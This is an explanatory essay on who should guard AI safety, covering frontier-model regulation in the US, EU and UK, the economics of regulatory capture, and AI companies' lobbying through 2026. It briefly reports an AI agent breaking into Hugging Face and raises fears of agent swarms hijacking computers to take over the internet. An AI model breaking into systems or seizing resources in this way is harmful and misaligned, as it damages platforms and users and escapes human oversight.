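# Who should guard AI safety: companies, open communities or public institutions

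## What does guarding AI safety involve, and who could do it?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Lawmakers worry most about AI help with biological and chemical weapons, about cyberattacks, and about models escaping their operators' control. A guardian of AI safety is anyone who holds some of the power to decide which systems are safe enough to build and release, whether by setting safety standards, testing models, or permitting, restricting or withdrawing them. AI companies, open-source communities and governments all claim part of that power.

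The argument over who should guard AI safety goes back to 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI itself called for governments to license the most powerful models and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, describes how President Trump's administration then set out to remove rules for AI and to stop individual states from writing their own. The administration began to hesitate in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

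### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These models are general-purpose tools. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists software development, cybersecurity, scientific research and public services among their uses, and notes that people now connect them to platforms that let the models operate a computer.

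Laws need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level", and lawmakers have chosen different ones. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of computing power), and officials can add smaller models by name. California's law applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

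Training produces a set of weights, the numbers the model has learned. They scale the signals passing through the network and so determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until its safeguards stop working.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, which it can withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models this way. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Fully open-source models are much rarer. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition also requires the developer to release the code for preparing the data and training the model, and to describe the data well enough for others to build something similar. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released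 in September 2025, is one of the few large models with this degree of openness. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Initiative disagrees because Llama's licence forbids some uses.

For safety, the line that counts is the one between weights a developer keeps and weights it publishes. A developer can patch, restrict or switch off a closed model for every user at once. After publication nobody can do that, because the copies sit on other people's machines. (How much danger this adds depends partly on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.)

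### Seven powers

Guarding AI safety involves several jobs, which different bodies could do. Someone sets the standard for what counts as too dangerous and what precautions developers must take. Someone tests models against that standard, and someone decides whether to permit training or release. Someone also chooses who gets access, since a model that finds software flaws may help a bank's security team but be dangerous if it is widely available. After release, someone has to monitor how the model is used, someone may have to withdraw it, and if it causes harm, someone has to pay a fine or compensate the victims.

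Three public bodies come up often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same for the British government. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The table shows who held each power in December 2026.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
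|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Developers write safety frameworks; California makes large developers publish them | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice for the detail | Developers; AISI advises government |
| Testing | Developers; CAISI by voluntary agreement | Developers; AI Office can run its own evaluations | Developers; AISI, with no regulatory power behind it |
| Permitting training or release | Developers; no licence in law, but federal officials have limited a release | Developers; no licence, but the Commission can evaluate before release | Developers |
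| Choosing who gets access | Developers, with federal officials for some models | Developers; Commission can restrict market access | Developers |
| Monitoring use | Developers; critical incidents reported under California law | Developers; serious incidents reported to the AI Office | Developers |
| Withdrawing a model | Developers; Commerce Department, through export controls | Developers; AI Office can order a model off the market | Developers |
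| Answering for harm | Developers, in court under general law | Developers, through fines and claims in national courts | Developers, in court under general law |

For open-weight models, the "developers" entry in the rows on access, monitoring and withdrawal overstates what developers can do, because they lose those powers once they publish the weights.

The American column also simplifies what has happened. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on 2 June, directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement.

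Ten days later the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and its sibling Fable. Anthropic took both models offline, and they stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved the partners one by one, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, says a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, argue that a pending Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what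 the administration already does. The US government therefore has something close to a power to require permission for releases, though no statute defines it. This power does not extend to open-weight models. In August, presidential advisers told companies that the voluntary tests would not cover those models for now.

CAISI, the body with the expertise, has had little to do with any of this. It has agreements for early access with all five major American developers and had completed more than 40 assessments by the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it lacks permanent legal standing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and that its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The British institute,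 AISI, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In the safety documents for their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic list flaws that AISI found but none from CAISI. Yet AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so it has to persuade others to act.

American states have filled part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's follows in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028. These laws still leave a good deal to the companies. California made binding a standard that the developers had largely written themselves, since much of its statute, according to Brookings'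 *What is California's AI safety law*, codifies practices the major developers already claim to follow.

Only the EU has put most of the public powers into one statute. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines run to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also lists evaluation before release, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, includes the power to have a model taken off the market. The Office started gently. Its first formal step, on 29 August, was to send [requests for information](#), some of them about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use, according to Mondaq's *The European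 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### The candidates

Developers already hold most of the seven powers by default. The strongest argument for leaving those powers with them is that nobody else knows the models as well or can fix a fault as fast.

Open communities are the researchers, programmers and users who build, study and adapt models in public. The best argument for them is that many independent people can inspect and repair an open model, and no single owner can shape the rules to favour itself. Meta and Nvidia publish model weights and campaign for open models, but they are not open communities, because each company decides alone what to release. Community stewardship, in which contributors, users or a representative public govern a model or its rules, is so far much less common than release by a company.

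Public institutions include legislatures, regulators, courts and government testing bodies. Only they can bind every developer, including reckless ones, and they are accountable, at least in principle, to the people who bear the risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren appealed to this power to bind developers in December 2026, when she argued that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress has to pass laws (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

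Most existing arrangements are hybrids, and the best argument for them is that they can combine a company's knowledge with another body's authority. One example is the EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign as a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; X accepted only the chapter on safety and security; and Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

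The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September 2026, is a looser arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, within limits, how its controls are tested. The administration has, however, given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

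Another hybrid is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. A self-regulatory organisation is also a hybrid. It is an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one for AI.

### Four tests for a guardian

A guardian needs enough expertise to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Without it, the guardian will block and approve models more or less at random. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons for acting harder to understand. Expertise also has to reach whoever makes the decision, and in CAISI's case it apparently did not.

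The groups that could guard AI safety have different incentives to make the right decision. A developer earns money by releasing a model and bears only part of the loss if the model harms strangers. Officials can have the opposite problem, because they are blamed for approving a product that causes a disaster but hear little about delaying a useful one. Volunteers who maintain an open model face neither pressure, but they may have little reason to do months of dull testing.

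Others can hold a guardian of AI safety to account only if it publishes its rules and gives its reasons, and if there is somewhere to appeal. The American threshold for a covered model is classified. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. In the EU, by contrast, any person or company can file a complaint with the AI Office about a suspected breach.

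One test of a guardian is whether anyone can undo its mistakes. If the June shutdown was an error, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days to it. A developer that wrongly releases a closed model can withdraw it, though it can't undo the harm already done. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. The result of this test therefore depends on the power being used as well as on the guardian, and a body good enough to order a temporary halt may not be good enough to approve an irreversible release.

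### The gatekeeping charge

Critics say the leading AI companies ask for safety rules that they can afford to meet but smaller rivals cannot. The rules then keep competitors out of the market, whether or not the rules make anyone safer.

That is a claim about both motives and effects, which need separate evidence. A company that honestly fears its own products may still back a rule that ruins its competitors, and a company acting purely out of self-interest may lobby for one that happens to protect the public. On effects, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process would demand, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. This could be true even if the companies were acting in good faith. On motives, Axios offers only the suggestive fact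 that the people lobbying hardest for regulation have the most money and computing power. It also notes that they have the most to lose from a slowdown. Lobbying for one would be odd if the danger were invented, unless the rules would slow everybody else down more.

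## How could safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

A costly rule can benefit a company if it costs the company's rivals more. Economists explained how in three papers between 1971 and 1983, and critics who accuse AI companies of gatekeeping apply the same ideas to AI.

### The economics behind the charge

Stigler (1971) argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry with political influence could ask the government for money, but new firms would enter to claim a share. Established firms therefore tend to prefer a rule that keeps new firms out. Voters rarely stop them because each voter loses too little from any one rule to study it. An industry that a politician turns down, however, will work to elect someone more favorable to it.

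Stigler overstated his case. An essay marking the paper's fiftieth anniversary on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, lists this first among the paper's five weaknesses. His own data are less one-sided than his conclusion. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, so Stigler's theory is compatible with the small-firm exemptions in current AI laws.

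When the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones. Instead, he found that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of those rules (Yandle, 1983, *Bootleggers and Baptists*). He explained this by analogy with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws in public, and bootleggers support them too because their legal competitors have to shut for the day.

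The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is slightly off, because bootleggers profit by selling what the law forbids, whereas an AI company that asked for safety rules would profit by selling what the rules allow. Yandle's example of London's weavers fits better. In the thirteenth century, they secured a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to change their cloth.

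Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed when a dominant firm profits from a rule that raises its rivals' costs. This strategy can be profitable immediately, whereas selling below cost to drive out a competitor loses money now in the hope of profits later. When a rival's costs rise, it produces less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

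Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in what it costs a competitor to supply one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The terms ε and η measure how strongly customers and competitors, respectively, respond to a change in price. For example, if the market share is 60%, ε is 1 and η is 2, a rule that adds $1 to the competitors' cost per unit raises the price by about 44 cents. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. With a share of 95%, the price rises by only 9 cents, so a firm that already has nearly the whole market gains little by raising its competitors' costs.

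But much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule is fixed, because a developer pays for lawyers, audits and documentation whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Fixed costs don't enter ΔMC. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak point out that the early theory concerned variable costs, then extend it to fixed ones. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a fixed cost that everyone bears cancels out when we compare the options on offer, as long as everyone still finds it worth taking part. A fixed compliance cost therefore changes competition only if it is large enough to make a developer leave the market or never enter it.

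### A safety rule in practice: American meat inspection

Meat inspection is a useful historical test because it was a real safety measure in an industry with a few dominant firms. By the 1880s the large Chicago meatpackers were shipping cheap refrigerated beef across the country and displacing local slaughterhouses. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the 1891 inspection law partly to the fears of those slaughterhouses and of farmers who sold to the packers, so at first it was small firms that used a safety rule against the dominant ones.

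By 1906 the packers had become better at lobbying. They blocked the bills that would have hurt them, got the government to pay for more inspection, and had the rules extended to their smaller competitors, according to *The Big Meat*, a study of their lobbying. This is close to what Stigler's theory predicts, but the packers didn't create the demand for the law. Libecap and Law (2003) find in *Corruption and Reform* that rival producers, officials and consumers had long blocked one another's plans for federal food and drug regulation, until journalists' exposés helped build enough public support to break the deadlock.

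Both accounts can be true, since public alarm may get a law passed while the industry decides much of its content. The packers were also innovators in meat safety, so the companies that gained from the rules were among those that knew most about the problem. Similarly, the leading AI developers are among those that know most about AI's risks, and they could also benefit from safety rules.

### What a fixed cost does

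Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. The figures in this table are illustrative, not estimates of any actual law's cost.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Burden if the rule covers everyone | Burden with a $500 million revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Challenger at the line | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Challenger just below it | $499 million | 2% | None |
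| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | None |

Without a threshold, the rule would probably put the start-up out of business but barely affect the incumbent. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had a similar but milder effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, cites a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and a 0.1% to 0.6% rise in production costs. The review's more robust finding is that the costs fell on small firms and the resulting concentration benefited large ones.

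The threshold exempts the start-up but moves the burden to the challenger. Once its revenue reaches $500 million, the challenger pays 2% of that revenue, a hundred times the incumbent's share. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to earn back the $10 million. It might reasonably stop growing for a while, or sell itself to a company that already complies. An incumbent that wanted protection would have little reason to fear the $20 million start-up, so it could support the exemption and look generous.

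A revenue threshold also misses some of the danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds draw sharp lines between companies. A developer with $20 million in revenue and a very dangerous model would be exempt here. A threshold based on computing power or capability would cover that developer, but would put the 50% burden back on a small company. Lawmakers can soften the jump by phasing in duties or paying for small developers' tests, but they can't remove the conflict entirely, because some small companies may build dangerous models.

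How much $10 million matters also depends on where in the market a developer competes. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the top of the market tends towards a few companies even without regulation, because training a leading model is very expensive and running it for one more customer is cheap. A developer that can pay for frontier training can probably find another $10 million. Vipra and Korinek expected much fiercer competition behind the frontier. A uniform rule would harm competition most there, among models that are generally less dangerous.

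A small developer that gives its model's weights away might earn $20 million a year from hosting and support. The revenue threshold would exempt it, however capable the model is and however many people download it. If the developer instead belonged to a company with $50 billion in revenue from other products, the rule would apply. The company could easily pay the $10 million, but the free model may bring in nothing to offset it, so the company may decide not to publish the weights.

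In both cases $10 million was the cost of duties that a developer can carry out before release, such as testing. If the rule also required the developer to monitor how people use the model, or to withdraw it after an accident, a developer that had made the weights public could not comply, however much it spent.

Lawmakers can also write rules that favour open developers. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a regulation that imposes a compliance cost on developers unless their models meet the legal definition of open. This kind of exemption protects open developers from a cost that might keep them out of the market. It also gives closed developers a financial reason to publish their weights, even when keeping them private would be safer.

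### Queues, bans and standards

A rule that requires approval before release causes delay as well as compliance costs. Stigler gives drastic examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) to start up since 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959. The U.S. Congress eventually reversed course on airlines with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which made the entry of new carriers an explicit aim of policy.

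A safety review can hurt start-ups even if the regulator approves every model. An established AI company can keep selling last year's model while officials examine the new one, but a start-up with one product and a year's cash cannot wait so easily. Drug approval has a similar effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still improve health on balance.

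A cheaper substitute can threaten an incumbent. Stigler's example is butter producers, who would like the government to suppress margarine. For a company that sells access to closed models, the substitute is a free open-weight model. A law could ban open weights without mentioning them by requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model, which a developer can't do once others have downloaded the weights.

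The US government set up an AI safety board in 2024, and none of its 22 members represented a start-up. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz then argued in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that the real purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. According to the op-ed, large companies can safely praise open models because the rules will apply only when one becomes a competitive threat. The firm has a commercial interest in this argument, since it invests in technology start-ups. Its op-ed also quotes a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that nobody can pull an open model back after release. Hassabis is right about that, even though Google might gain from a ban.

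Standards can favour incumbents in less obvious ways. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article that opposes most technology-specific laws, Dickinson (2026) argues that dominant technology companies often promote rules that mirror their own internal practices and call them best practices. Competitors with different designs or less money then struggle to comply. One example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed quickly to head off a stricter ballot initiative. Industry groups tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it, and in its own assessment the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the law gave users more rights.

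California's frontier AI law probably cost the major developers little, since it largely follows their own practices. That is consistent with gatekeeping, but also with legislators having looked for the best existing precautions and found them at the companies with the largest safety teams. A standard that specifies a result, such as a model's resistance to a certain kind of misuse, gives incumbents less of an advantage than one that prescribes their method, but it requires a test that can measure the result.

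Incumbents could gain a similar advantage through the people who run the tests, even if the law stayed the same. If evaluators learn their work on the incumbents' models, borrow the incumbents' tests or depend on their money, an unfamiliar design may take longer to pass or look riskier than it is.

### Agreed slowdowns

A collective slowdown can protect incumbents even though it restrains them too. Salop and Scheffman show that an equal rise in every firm's costs can increase an industry's profits if barriers keep new firms out and customers go on buying when prices rise. Firms can also profit by restricting supply together, as a cartel does. If the leading AI developers agreed not to train larger models for a year, each would save the cost of a training run and could go on selling its current models without fear that a rival would release a better one.

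Companies that were honestly afraid of a race would also ask for safety rules. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may lead developers to release models faster and spend less on safety research, and that a more concentrated market might ease this pressure. They also expect concentration to bring higher prices and more regulatory capture.

A cartel and a sincere safety pact have the same weakness, because any member can cheat and outsiders can carry on as before. Members of either would therefore want a government to enforce the agreement, so the terms they propose tell us more about their motives than the request for enforcement does. A safety pact has to limit dangerous training or releases, but it doesn't need to fix prices, divide up customers or stop a newcomer from matching models already on sale. Members could show good faith by leaving those matters to competition and letting outsiders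 verify the limits on training and releases.

### Capture towards strict rules and towards weak ones

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites the paper for three features of the industry that make capture likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

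Regulators who can't keep up with the technology have to ask developers what a new model can do and which precautions are practical, which gives those companies influence over the rules. Concentration in the industry also gives them influence, because lobbying suffers from free riders: every company benefits from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can invest more in lobbying, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

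Metcalf's case for caution is convincing, but we can't predict from these features what companies will use their influence for. Officials who can't check a company's warnings can't check its reassurances either, so the company might use their ignorance to win strict rules that hurt its rivals, weak rules, or no rules at all.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a study by researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, looked for signs of corporate capture in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns. The count shows that such behaviour was widely reported, but not how often it changed a law.

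Companies can use their safety work to argue against regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) also serve as tools for influencing the law. If a company persuades legislators that its own methods have dealt with a problem, the legislators have less reason to write a rule about it.

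*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rules. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and performance compared with having no rules. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason for suspicion when the makers of general-purpose models ask legislators to regulate only how those models are used.

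Overly strict rules hurt rival companies, which have lawyers and lobbyists and will complain loudly, while overly weak rules hurt the public, which on Stigler's account rarely notices. So we should expect to hear more about strict rules than weak ones, even if weak ones are the more common problem. A company can also pursue both kinds of capture at once by supporting a mild law it already obeys to head off a stricter one.

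### How to tell concern from gatekeeping

A company's financial interest in a rule is a good reason to check the company's claims about the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Sincere people can also favour their employer without meaning to. Safety staff at a large developer will naturally recommend the precautions they know, and may never have worked anywhere too small to afford them. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, accepts that firms can shape rules in their own interest without any corruption.

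Stigler looked for motives in the rules themselves. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so concern for the roads can't explain the difference.

Stigler then compared truck weight limits across the states. Limits tended to be higher where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucking, and where farmers owned many trucks. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, as we would expect if legislators cared about road damage, although his estimate of this effect for six-wheel trucks is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The interests of both the railways and the public seem to have shaped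 the limits.

The same comparison would work for AI. If a proposal treats two equally dangerous models differently, and the only relevant difference is that one competes with the proposer's product, gatekeeping explains the proposal better than safety does. Open weights are a harder case, because publishing them creates both competition and a real difference in risk. We would have to ask whether the proposal's rules start at the level of capability where being unable to recall a model matters, or at the level where open models begin to take customers.

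Another way to judge a company's motives is to see how it responds to an amendment that keeps the safety protection but removes the commercial advantage. For example, legislators could offer small developers free testing or accept any method that achieves the same result. A company that mainly wants safety should have no objection, so insisting on the original version suggests that it wants protection from competitors. Other signs are whether the company gave the same warnings before it became a market leader and whether it holds back profitable products when no rule requires it to. Neither is conclusive, since caution can be good for a company's reputation.

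We can judge a safety rule's effects without considering intent, because a rule can hold challengers back even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) proposes that courts ask whether the conduct puts rivals at enough of a cost disadvantage to let the accused firm raise its price. A fall in the number of AI developers wouldn't be enough to show that a rule is holding challengers back, because the cost of training pushes companies out anyway. But if developers cluster just below the $500 million revenue threshold, or sell themselves to incumbents as they approach it, then the rule is holding them back.

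## Have AI companies used safety to shut out rivals?

Leading AI developers have asked for safety rules since 2023. Legislators have enacted few of them, so most of the evidence about gatekeeping comes from what the companies proposed, what they opposed, and how far they restrained themselves when no law required it.

### Licences and SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. OpenAI led the market at the time, and a licensing requirement is a direct barrier to entry. Altman also asked the senators not to burden smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, though exempting them would pose little threat to a market leader.

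OpenAI's later conduct fits the charge less well. In June 2023 TIME reported that the company had lobbied EU officials against classing its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. OpenAI faced more competitors by then, so it had more reason to ask for licensing if it wanted to keep them out. Its support for strict rules seems to have been strongest when none were about to be written.

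Open-source developers responded to the licensing idea in October 2023, on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement whose signatories argued that openness makes AI safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power and damage competition. Yann LeCun, a signatory and then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a separate claim about motives when he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of attempting regulatory capture.

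California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of what different groups wanted from AI regulation. The 2024 bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

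OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Anthropic first asked for changes, including removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had happened. After legislators made some of these changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These positions are hard to reconcile with gatekeeping, because three of the largest incumbents fought a bill that exempted nearly all their smaller rivals, and the amendments Anthropic wanted made the bill milder for every company it covered.

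Developers of open models had a better complaint, because a general duty to be able to shut models down would have effectively banned open weights. Legislators narrowed the duty to copies the developer still controlled, which removed that effective ban and kept most of the protection. Meta still objected because it feared liability for what others did with its models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Investors, by contrast, had attacked the bill as a threat to small developers.

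### Sacks and LeCun against Anthropic

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's second attempt, the transparency law now in force. A month later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

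Amodei replied that the California law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Both points answer the accusation about start-ups, but not a worry about larger challengers nearing the threshold. Still, the law mostly requires developers to publish and report information, which costs little compared with $500 million in revenue.

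LeCun repeated his charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for espionage and a US senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told the senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they wanted open models regulated out of existence. The hackers had used a closed model, so the incident was weak evidence for restricting open ones.

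Anthropic's record on open models is mixed. Amodei told the Senate in early testimony that open-source models were going down a dangerous path, according to *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that accuses him of wanting to ban his competition. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that in July 2026 the company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights, but Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He has also backed limits on chip exports to China. Both measures would hold back the Chinese developers who give away some of the main substitutes for Claude, but they also have a plausible security purpose. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic is motivated by security and how much by competition.

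In March 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model, OpenAI sent the White House a policy paper in which it named DeepSeek as a risk and suggested that allied countries ban Chinese models that threatened security. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. It was asking for stricter rules on a competitor and looser ones on itself, which is closer to the gatekeeping charge than anything in SB 1047.

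Anthropic, by contrast, gave its warnings before it led the market. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in July 2023, when his company was far behind OpenAI. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached only $1.4 billion in March 2025, and that some in Silicon Valley already believed he wanted to shut out the competition. However, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down after Anthropic moved ahead.

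### The September 2026 call to slow down

The idea first had support inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. According to Willison, they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development, but did not say when the tools should be used. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

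On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

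Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

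Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be more useful now that researchers have models worth studying. This is a reasonable explanation, but a pause would also serve Anthropic better in 2026 than in 2023, because it would lock in a stronger position. He says that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A sincere plan would have to offer this to get developers to join, but a cartel would offer it too, so the offer alone doesn't show whether the motive is safety.

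Altman agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Constantin's (2026) *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but also wanted open models to thrive, and warned against control by a handful of companies.

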